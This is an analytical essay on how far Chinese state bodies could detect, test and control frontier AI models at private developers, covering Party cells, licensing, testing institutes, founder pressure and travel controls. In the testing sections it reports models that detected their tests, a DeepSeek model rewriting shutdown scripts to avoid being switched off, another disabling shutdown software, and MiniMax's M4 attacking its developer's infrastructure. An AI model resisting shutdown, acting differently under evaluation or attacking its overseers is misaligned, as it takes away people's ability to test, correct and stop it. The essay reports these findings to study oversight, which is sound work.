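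Most Party cells do little that would worry a founder. They organise study sessions, sports events, singing competitions and blind dates. The company pays the members' wages. By the Party's own count in 2021, 64% of Party committee secretaries in private firms were also senior managers. A secretary who is also a manager can keep the Party informed, but can also stop the cell from interfering with the firm.

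CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019) describes Party representatives inside foreign firms who demanded a say in layoffs and promotions. In 2020 Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the business federation, proposed that Party cells in private firms control personnel decisions, monitor conduct inside the company and carry out audits. A founder would find it much harder to ignore a cell with those powers.

Researchers have found that private firms with Party cells are more likely to sign labour contracts with their staff and provide social insurance. Zheng, Xie and Yuan, using data from 2004 to 2015, found that private companies with a cell did less to make their accounts look better than they were, especially when the chief executive was a Party member. This is the most relevant result for a firm that might want to hide the cost of a secret model. Zhang and Liu studied listed private companies in which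 the state had acquired more than 5% between 2013 and 2020, and found that profits fell, and fell further in firms that had not had a cell before. They partly blame the new Party organisations, which employ people to do Party work full time.

Much of this evidence is correlational. A founder who wants to please officials may set up a cell and also sign proper labour contracts, without one causing the other. The orders in question are also fairly easy for a firm to follow. Signing a contract with an engineer is much easier than handing over the company's best model, so these studies are weak evidence that a cell could make a founder obey an order that required a large sacrifice.

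A cell may be more useful to the state as a source of information. It reports regularly to a higher Party organisation outside the company, which is why Zheng, Xie and Yuan compare it to a nerve ending. An official who could not evaluate a model might still hear from a Party member on the research team that the firm had a better one. The state would then be relying on the engineer's understanding instead of its own. One of Almén and Carlsson's interviewees expected the Party's presence to grow suddenly in any company that developed something the Party considered critical.

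If AI systems took over most of the research, though, the few remaining insiders might include no Party members. The Party's constitution would not require a cell if the whole company had fewer than three Party members.

### Licences

The CAC's main rules for AI developers, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in China. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it launches. An app that runs on a model another company has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

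The process lets officials see where the firm gets its training data, how its algorithm works and what safety controls it has. The assessment mostly covers the model's output, including on political subjects. The process can be quick, as when Baidu released its Ernie chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect. Developers had filed 346 services by April 2025, according to Hogue-Spears.

The CAC can keep a firm out of the Chinese consumer market by refusing or delaying a filing. Other licences give officials similar power. At Weibo, for example, the operating companies that hold its Chinese licences and investments brought in 85.9% of its revenue in 2025. One of those licences, for online cultural products, expires on 30 December 2026, and Weibo is still discussing another, for internet publishing, with the authorities. A company in this position has good reason to keep officials happy, and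 an official who wants to punish it can leave an application unanswered.

However, the Interim Measures regulate the service and not the model, so they do not cover research or internal tools, which is a large gap. A developer could train a model and use it to write software, trade shares or design its successor without filing anything. MiniMax offers some of M4's withheld abilities only to selected research institutions, and this may also be exempt if those institutions do not count as the public. A firm with decisive capability would have a strong reason to keep its best model for internal use, where the CAC's filing rules do not apply.

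Hogue-Spears is more confident in the system and expects that Beijing will need to add little to its existing rules when China has a Mythos-level model. The CAC could set new standards that extend its assessment from content to capability. Developers would then have to disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities, report changes after retraining and accept conditions on who may use the model. Non-binding official guidance from September 2025 already provides some of the groundwork, as it grades AI systems by their level of intelligence and lists loss of control as a risk.

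This is convincing for a model the firm wants to release. But the firm goes to the CAC only when it wants to open a public service, so stricter tests at that point would not reveal a model the firm never meant to offer. To reach internal models, the CAC would need a different trigger, such as the amount of compute used in a training run. It would also need people who could test the models.

### Exchanging a veto for information

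An official's powers differ a good deal in the knowledge they require:

| Power | What the official has to know |
|---|---|
| Block a new investor | Who is buying, and how much |
| Withdraw state money | Whether the firm can do without it |
| Suspend a public chatbot | What it has told users |
| Forbid all training runs above a fixed size | How much compute the firm is using |
| Forbid only dangerous training runs | What the finished model will be able to do |
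| Demand the firm's best model | Whether the firm has a better one |

Officials could use the simpler powers to get information they lack. The securities regulator, for example, could refuse to approve DeepSeek's listing until the firm agreed to report every large training run, or to let a rival developer examine its models. In the earlier inequality, p × s × L > G, a veto over money or licences raises L, the loss the firm faces. The resulting reports and inspections raise p, the chance that the state notices defiance in time.

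After the listing, the firm would still need the regulator's approval to issue more shares, but if it had enough money it might never need to issue any. A golden share would give the state a say whether or not the firm was raising money. Its terms could give the state's director a veto over any training run above a certain size, much as WangTouTongDa has a veto over certain fundraising at Weibo. The director could enforce this limit with little technical knowledge by checking electricity bills and chip purchases.

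But a size limit would slow the developer that Beijing is counting on to catch up with the United States, and it would miss progress from better software on the same machines. To approve some large runs and refuse others, the director would have to judge what each model was likely to do well, which the firm's own engineers cannot always predict before training. The director would also depend for most of the evidence on the firm, which could hide a model by describing it as something more ordinary.

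## Can Chinese state bodies judge for themselves what a frontier model can do?

A state director who had to approve training runs would need some way to check the firm's claims about them. In China, the bodies that test AI models are mostly separate from those that can give developers orders. Public information about the most dangerous abilities of Chinese models has come largely from the developers themselves and from private or foreign testers.

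### What a tester needs

A tester first needs the right version of the model, because developers usually add guardrails that block dangerous requests and sometimes weaken a model before release. In October 2026 Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. An official who tested only the released model would have underestimated what Moonshot could build.

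A tester also needs access to a model while it is being developed. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. For example, Ma reports that attacks by MiniMax's M4 on the company's own infrastructure came to light during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning, and that MiniMax strengthened its defences as a result. An inspector who first saw M4 at its release would have been too late to prevent the attacks.

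Testing takes a lot of compute, because a model may succeed at a hard task only occasionally. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 succeeded in one of the ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so all ten could use up to a billion. If K3's true success rate was 10%, testers who made five attempts would have had a 41% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and they would have needed 22 attempts for a 90% chance.

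It takes skilled people to build such networks and to work out whether a failure comes from a weak model or a badly designed test. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft argues that governments should invest in this expertise and in secure infrastructure, and points out that they hold sensitive data especially valuable for testing. A Chinese ministry could, for example, try a model on a copy of the software that runs the power grid, which perhaps no AI developer has seen.

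Even a skilled tester can get a misleading result if the firm makes the model underperform, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Concordia AI, a private Chinese safety organisation, often saw signs that a DeepSeek model had detected its tests. In *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), it advises caution about two of the tests for this reason, including one of whether the model resists being shut down. Testers therefore need to see training records as well as scores, and to know what the firm's own staff use the model for.

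### The expertise-authority gap

In mid-2026 the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis described an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States. As it explains in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the people who know most about testing frontier models often cannot give orders, and the agencies that can give orders lack the specialists to evaluate the models. The main Chinese candidates fit this description fairly well:

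| Body | Power over a developer | Work on testing |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Can keep a chatbot from the Chinese public | Relies on technical bodies for help; looks mostly at content |
| CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry | Can advise the ministry | Runs a regular safety benchmark |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | None of its own | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| Beijing Academy of AI; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | None of their own | Building up the ability to evaluate models |
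| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Can investigate and detain | Strong in hacking; any model tests are secret |
| People's Liberation Army | Has its own channel to the top leadership | Follows commercial advances; any model tests are secret |

The CAC's most relevant work on frontier risk is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, issued it under the CAC's guidance in September 2025. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework may preview future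 standards.

To apply those five levels, someone still has to measure how intelligent a system is. A firm that kept its best model in-house could also score low on the other two criteria, since few people would be using the model, perhaps only for research. TC260 published a third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself and asks whether the speed of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Officials are evidently aware of the problem, but awareness alone does not give them the means to test a model themselves.

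CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, comes closest to being a regular state tester. In February 2026 it released a new safety benchmark that for the first time covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia welcomed the change in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* but noted that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The results for early 2026 covered AI agents on phones and similar devices, and the categories announced for the first half of the year included only part of the new benchmark.

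In one of its 2025 exercises, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which it needed no special access to test because anyone could download them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT works through an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and that it has found serious risks but published most results without names. The ministry could still be given the names. CAICT's reliance on the companies' cooperation is a larger weakness, because a firm with something to hide could decline to take part or submit an older model.

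Shanghai AI Laboratory has looked more directly at catastrophic risk. In July 2025, it and Concordia published a risk management framework that defines red lines, meaning outcomes that no developer should allow. In tests that year, the laboratory found that no recent model had crossed one, but those tests came before Mythos and M4.

The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, present it as China's counterpart to UK AISI. It is a network that includes CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy and Tsinghua University. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, drew on dozens of interviews and found that its main function was to represent China abroad. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several members do, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. A year later, the Asia Society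 still described it as a network that does no testing.

In March 2026 TC260 set up an AI safety working group that brings together some of the testers and the authorities. Its head is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to *AI Safety in China*, its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The group writes standards and does not inspect companies, but its members could be the start of an inspection body.

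The security ministries are the hardest to judge, because they would have no reason to publish any tests they run. They do follow AI software that is already public. When the agent program OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the industry ministry, CNCERT and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings about it within about two months. Asia Society notes that a bureau of the Ministry of Public Security regulates companies' network security, which could give police grounds to inspect the machines on which a firm trains its models. But the officers would be checking how well the firm keeps intruders out, and might not recognise an unusually capable model.

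The army has set up small groups to watch for commercial breakthroughs and bring them to military users. These groups have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen, while the leading start-ups are in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. They can learn that a firm has something interesting, but measuring its capability would take a different kind of specialist.

The US government relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Chinese government could order developers to provide access, but the Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI's do. If the leadership chose one body and ordered every developer to cooperate,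 that body could have the authority within days. Hiring and training the testers would take much longer, particularly when the developers want to hire the same people.

Chinese firms have also resisted disclosures far less sensitive than access to an unreleased model. The Asia Society reports that the National Data Administration, set up in 2023, met resistance in its early efforts to list the data that large companies hold.

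### Who found out first in 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Two days later, the Beijing city government announced in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) that evaluations put the model's overall intelligence close to that of the world's leading closed models. UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of the model's hacking ability on 23 July.

The two institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24%. But K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious stage, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

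British and American officials therefore had a rough measure of K3's hacking ability within a week, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. No comparable Chinese assessment is public. One contributor to ChinaTalk's essay took K3's quiet release as a sign that the government does not check new models for hacking or biological risks. That may be too strong, since a security ministry could have tested K3 in secret, and the same contributor says developers talk to regulators regularly and informally.

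The K3 tests show that a state can learn a lot about a model quickly once it is on sale, but those findings can soon go out of date. K3 solved 33.3% of tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, and three months later the uncut version of its successor solved 90.5%. A ministry relying on a careful assessment from July would have badly underestimated Moonshot in October, and only Moonshot had the uncut version to test.

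Z.ai noticed a similar jump in one of its own models in August. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, during which vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In December MiniMax itself announced M4's code-breaking and hacking abilities and decided which to leave out of the public version. In both cases the company that stood to gain from the release gave the first public warning. Firms may have told officials earlier, but there is no public example of a Chinese agency discovering a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or concealed.

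DeepSeek's 12-page policy of 3 December sets out how the firm will make such decisions and, as Liu explains, defines three tiers of model. In a given field of risk, such as hacking, an L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model, an L2 model equals or beats it but is still behind the frontier, and an L3 model has reached the frontier. DeepSeek will publish the weights of an L3 model only if its assessment shows a sufficient safety margin below the firm's red lines. When DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests that model without the guardrails that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the online service and the weights need separate approvals.

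The policy would give a ministry something to check, but its tiers are relative, so a model could fall from L3 to L1 as rivals improved without becoming any less dangerous. The tiers also govern only what DeepSeek may release, so an L3 model that the firm kept for its own use would need no release approval, even from the firm's own ethics committee.

### Testers outside and inside the firm

Concordia's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most detailed outside test of a Chinese developer in 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say over the findings. Concordia found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas it examined. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on its own. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in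 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Another Chinese safety group found in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

This is serious work, and Concordia published unwelcome results about its client. But its testers had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model requests and read the replies. They could not see its weights or training, or any stronger model that DeepSeek might have had. By the time the study appeared on 26 November, DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4.1-Flash.

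Some American government testers work more closely with a developer. The Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment, to judge whether the models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The government and Anthropic have also worked together to develop software safeguards against nuclear misuse.

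A Chinese ministry could go further and place inspectors inside a developer, where they could read training records and try unreleased models. But a firm that planned to defy the state could admit them and still run its best model on machines they did not know about. To detect this, the inspectors would need access to the firm's financial accounts and chip inventory as well as its models.

### Could officials manage without their own tests?

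Officials could learn much of what they want to know without a test, because an informer could tell them that a firm has a better model. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret model has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is then 92% if 50 people know and 23% if five do.

Informers are therefore most useful while a firm still needs many researchers, and much less useful if AI has replaced most of them. The calculation probably overstates the state's chance of hearing from one, because colleagues who hold shares in the same company have the same reason to keep quiet. An informer may also know that a model exists without knowing what it can do. MiniMax's own engineers had to run M4 before they learned that it could break encryption schemes.

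Officials could also use the model themselves. If one of the research institutions with access to M4's withheld abilities works for a security ministry, the ministry's hackers could compare M4 with their own tools. Even without understanding how MiniMax trained it, they could notice if it found flaws they had missed. This works only if the firm supplies its best version, which a defiant firm would avoid doing.

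Rival developers might be the best substitute for a state laboratory. They have the chips and the testers, and they already examine one another's products. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test, more than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had an interest in that result because it made the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro look cautious. Anyone could also obtain V4.1-Flash. To have Moonshot examine a secret DeepSeek model, the state would have to find the model and force DeepSeek to show it to a competitor.

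The ChinaTalk contributor who mentions informal contacts expects developers to tell regulators about a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it, because they fear a crackdown if they do not. That is plausible today, but a firm with decisive capability might no longer fear a crackdown.

Another contributor points out that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. The resulting bias is harder to correct when developers share the same interest. Nearly all of them have a reason to oppose licences for powerful models, for example, so consulting more of them will not remove the bias. But if officials ask whether DeepSeek is hiding a model, its competitors have a reason to expose it and DeepSeek has a reason to deny it, so officials can compare the accounts and demand evidence from both sides. Competition therefore helps the state more in catching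 a single firm than in judging the whole industry. It helps less if that firm pulls far ahead, because competitors who have never built anything as capable may not know what to look for.

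## Does control over founders and researchers give control over the capability?

Officials who cannot measure a model's capability can still pressure the people who built it. Chinese authorities have pressured founders for years, and since 2025 they have reportedly restricted individual AI researchers too. What the state gains from this pressure depends on how much of a developer's capability these people can hand over on demand and how much exists only while they keep working.

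### Jack Ma and Ant Group

The best-known case of a Chinese founder under pressure is Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled its payments affiliate, Ant Group. His trouble began with a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, in which he told senior bankers and officials that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that financial rules were holding back innovation. Ant was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong twelve days later, in a sale that would have raised more than $34 billion, a world record. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing there, and Ant called off the one in Hong Kong.

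Ma then disappeared from public view until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. Nobody has shown that the police detained him. In December 2020 the market regulator opened a monopoly investigation into Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Alibaba accepted the fine. Two days later Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, to loosen the ties between its payment app and its lending business, and to shrink its money-market fund.

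Ant gave in because nearly everything it sold required official permission. It needed licences to process payments, lend money and sell funds. Banks and other investors put up about 98% of the credit it arranged. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published draft rules that would make an online lender fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. For 100 billion yuan of such loans, Ant would have needed at least 30 billion of its own money instead of about 2 billion. Officials understood this business and could check from the accounts whether Ant had obeyed. Lawyers, accountants and ordinary programmers could make all the changes the officials wanted.

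But this famous case is weaker evidence than it seems that pressuring a founder works. Ma had no executive job at Ant, and the regulators acted against him and the company at the same time. The suspended listing and the lending rules would probably have forced Ant to restructure even if Ma had been living abroad. His long silence may have had more effect on other founders than on Ant, because they could see what might happen to them if they gave a critical speech.

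### What a detained founder could hand over

If the police detained the founder of an AI developer and demanded the firm's best model, the founder could tell a colleague to copy the weights. At a firm like DeepSeek, where Liang Wenfeng owns most of the shares, nobody would question the founder's authority to give that order. If the founder was honest about which file was best, the state would have a working model the same day.

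The founder could not hand over the ability to build the next model. Training one involves many decisions about which data to include, which experimental results to trust and when to give up on a failing run. Much of the knowledge behind these decisions is tacit and spread among dozens of engineers, and the founder may know little of it beyond which engineers to ask.

If the state arrested the founder, the outcome would depend on the founder's deputies. If they complied, the state would control the firm without its founder. They might instead resign and join a rival, leaving the state with a founder in custody and a model that becomes more outdated every week. They could also keep working but refuse the order. The police could arrest them too, but each arrest would remove someone the state needs to build the next model. The threat of arrest is therefore more useful to the state than an arrest,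 because a frightened founder who is still at work can persuade the engineers to stay. In Ant's case, the executives who carried out the regulators' orders did so from their own offices.

### The departures from Alibaba's Qwen team

Alibaba's loss of some of its best-known AI researchers in early 2026 gives some idea of how much capability leaves with a few people. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of the team that builds the Qwen models, resigned on 3 March. Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left at almost the same time. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, had left in January. Pan and Chen of Reuters counted Lin's resignation as the third senior departure of the year.

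The state had no known part in Lin's resignation. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which draws on Chinese press reports, links it to a reorganisation. Alibaba planned to split the Qwen team by function and merge the pieces into a larger laboratory, while Lin had argued for a year that the people working on different stages of training should work more closely together. At an emergency meeting the day after the news broke, team members questioned Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, about the reorganisation and their shortage of chips. Several credited Lin's leadership for what they had achieved with far fewer resources than competitors.

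Eight months after its technical lead left, Alibaba had not fallen behind its best Chinese rivals on coding. In November it released Qwen4-Max and said that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Companies choose which benchmarks to advertise, but outside test results also put the model level with those Chinese rivals. It was therefore premature for one contributor to ChinaTalk's essay to stop counting Alibaba among the leading laboratories by July, "now that everyone good at Qwen quit".

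The firm kept most of what it needed, including the code, the data, the chips and most of the team. It had Zhou Hao to replace Yu. It had hired Zhou earlier in the year from Google DeepMind, where he had led part of the reinforcement learning work on Gemini 3.0. The parting was also fairly friendly. On the afternoon after he resigned, Lin told his former colleagues online to keep working as planned. If the police had taken him away, they might have been too frightened or too angry to keep working.

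Nobody knows how good Qwen4-Max would have been if Lin had stayed, but investors evidently think he took something valuable with him. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) reports that they valued his new company at $2 billion in August and $5 billion in November. The November figure deserves less weight, because that round raised only tens of millions of dollars for less than 2% of the company. Pragmatik is also hard to compare with the team Lin left, because it is working on AI agents for digital and physical tasks.

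Beijing lost little when Lin moved. Pragmatik is in Shanghai, and *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) found that one of its first investors was a 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the city government. But Hui joined Meta, where any know-how he brought became useful to an American company.

The Qwen case suggests that a developer can lose its technical leader and stay near the frontier if the rest of the team remains. If so, the state could arrest a founder with less damage to a capability the country needs. But holding the founder would also give the state less leverage over the firm, because colleagues determined to resist could carry on without that person.

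### Know-how in weapons programmes

Weapons programmes offer better evidence of what happens when a state has the documents but lacks the people. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 article. They found that designers relied on judgement they learned from one another and through testing, and that no set of drawings or computer programs captured it completely. They argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have to reinvent part of the craft.

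The first Soviet atomic bomb is one of their examples. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet physicists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945. They took until August 1949 to test a close copy, longer than the Americans had taken to invent the original. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors.

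A ministry that seized a developer's weights and code but lost its engineers would be better placed than the Soviets were with the stolen bomb design. The Soviets had to build a bomb before the design was of any use, but the ministry could run the model as soon as it had enough chips. It would need the engineers' know-how only to build a successor, and it could then hire engineers from other Chinese developers, who already have most of that know-how. If one firm had pulled far ahead, however, its rivals' engineers would lack the knowledge that had put it there, and the ministry might need years to rediscover it.

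### When AI does more of the research

The importance of any one person should fall as AI systems take over research. Alibaba described an early version of this in a September press release. According to Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max spent a month improving itself in fully automated runs. It designed training procedures, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed its own errors. After 33 cycles, its score on Artificial Analysis's index had risen from 40 to 45. Post-training had been Yu Bowen's job at Alibaba, and the model was doing part of it six months after he left. These are the company's own claims, though, and improving an existing model is easier than building one from scratch.

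Automating research would change what the state could take by force. It is hard to make an unwilling engineer share their judgement about a failing training run. If a model can make the same judgements, anyone with its weights and enough chips can use it. A ministry that captured such a system might continue the firm's research with a few cooperative staff. But if the firm kept its machines, it could continue its research with half its staff in custody. In either case, detaining the founder would matter less, unless the system had been trained to follow only the founder's instructions.

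For now, though, Chinese developers still need their researchers, and the state has begun to treat them accordingly.

### How the travel controls grew

Chinese authorities have long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. The restrictions on private AI developers appear to have begun as advice. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates this to March 2025, when Beijing reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, without banning such trips outright. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials feared leaks, purchases of Chinese technology by American companies, and the arrest of an executive whom Washington could use as a bargaining chip.

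Stricter measures at DeepSeek came to light at about the same time. Staff began handing their passports to the company soon after its R1 model made it famous, according to The Next Web's 2026 article *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The article dates this to March "this year", but it almost certainly happened in March 2025, since R1 came out in January 2025. The stated reason was that employees might have access to state or commercial secrets. Companies sometimes presented the arrangement as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

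Some other engineers in private firms had to report their foreign trips to the authorities but did not necessarily need permission. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they must now get approval before any trip abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries the full report. Officials chose these people by how important they judged them to be to the country, not only by rank or employer. The report does not identify the approving body or say how many people are on the list. The report came a month after Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. During that case, the authorities had reportedly barred two of the start-up's founders from leaving the country.

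The controls began to cover some families in September. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for a short trip. It was unclear whether this applied to the families of all restricted staff. *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Beijing plans to lengthen the list over time. Controlling the family makes it safer to let the executive travel, because a founder who goes to a conference in Singapore has a strong reason to come back if the children are in Hangzhou.

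All of this comes from a few unnamed sources. Many outlets carried the story, but most repeated Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. The passport claim is the weakest. The Next Web cites Bloomberg as reporting that firms other than DeepSeek were collecting passports, but the Bloomberg text in ThePrint mentions this practice only at state-owned enterprises. The general trend toward tighter travel controls is more certain, because the government published new rules on leaving the country in the same period.

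### The law on exit bans

An exit ban is an order or informal instruction that stops a person from leaving China. The main statute, the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, lets central government departments ban citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests. In July 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation that applies this idea to technology, which took effect on 15 September (Xinhua, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*, 2026).

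Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism translation, 2026) lets the commerce ministry and other departments ban citizens from leaving China for breaking export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on the length of these bans, whereas bans for its other offences, such as leaving the country illegally, last between six months and three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to tell the person in writing why they imposed the ban and how to challenge it, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of that exception, a researcher in a sensitive field might not learn of a ban until they reach the airport.

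ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports the CAC's statement that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activity and that ordinary travellers need not worry. AI engineers have more reason to worry. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. They recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. An engineer might therefore commit an offence just by explaining a training method to a friend at a foreign laboratory. The rights group HRIC (2026) points out that a provincial government can impose an exit ban for illegal acts abroad that endanger national security once a Chinese embassy has verified them.

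Song and Guan also stress that Article 4 requires a violation and that a person's job or employer is not enough. The approval system Bloomberg described goes further than Article 4, because officials select people for their importance, regardless of what they have done. Its legal basis is not public. It could rest on the broad power in the 2012 law, or on China's state secrets law, under which people in classified posts need permission to go abroad. It might also have no formal basis, and an engineer whose employer depends on official goodwill is unlikely to demand one.

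Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's custody of travel documents from a legal exit ban, which only a competent authority can impose and which border officers enforce. The distinction would matter in court, but an engineer whose employer holds their passport can't board an international flight even without an exit ban.

### Whether the controls keep talent in China

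The controls probably keep the most important researchers within the state's reach. Someone on the list who wants to join a foreign laboratory now has to deceive an official or cross the border secretly, probably leaving family behind. The controls are a real gain for a state that wants to be able to summon, question or arrest the people behind a powerful model.

The restrictions may also push people out earlier. Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with global ambitions might have to choose between staying for good and leaving earlier in their careers. This is likely because officials select people by importance and cannot list those whose importance they have not yet noticed. A talented graduate could therefore decide to go abroad before having a first big success. Hui Binyuan, born in 1999, joined Alibaba in 2022 and left for Meta a few months before the wider restrictions became public.

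Researchers abroad may also hesitate to return. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* warns ambitious scientists that going back to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. It cites Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who returned to work on China's early weapons programmes and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. The article also says there have been no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies. Zhou Hao's move from Google DeepMind to Alibaba is at least a partial exception, but it came before the May report, so it does not show that the controls are harmless.

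China was keeping more of its researchers well before it restricted their travel. The think tank MacroPolo, which tracks authors at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top-tier researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, though it gives no source and does not say how many of these people were Chinese. Money and American suspicion probably explain more of the change than any travel rule. The Australian Institute of International Affairs describes how, in 2020, the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu left Los Angeles for Beijing, where he got his own lavishly funded institute. In the US, his ideas had been on the margins and his background had drawn suspicion.

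However, travel controls in China can deter only the minority of researchers settled abroad who were considering a return. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. Most of them were evidently not about to return, with or without the controls.

China gains researchers from the controls only if they keep more in than they deter from coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls five leading researchers would leave China each year and eight would arrive, a net gain of three. If controls stop four of the five from leaving but halve the arrivals, the net gain is still three. Any larger fall in arrivals would leave China worse off. Arrivals like Zhou also bring knowledge from foreign laboratories that researchers who have never left China lack. No figures yet show how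 departures or arrivals have changed since May 2026.

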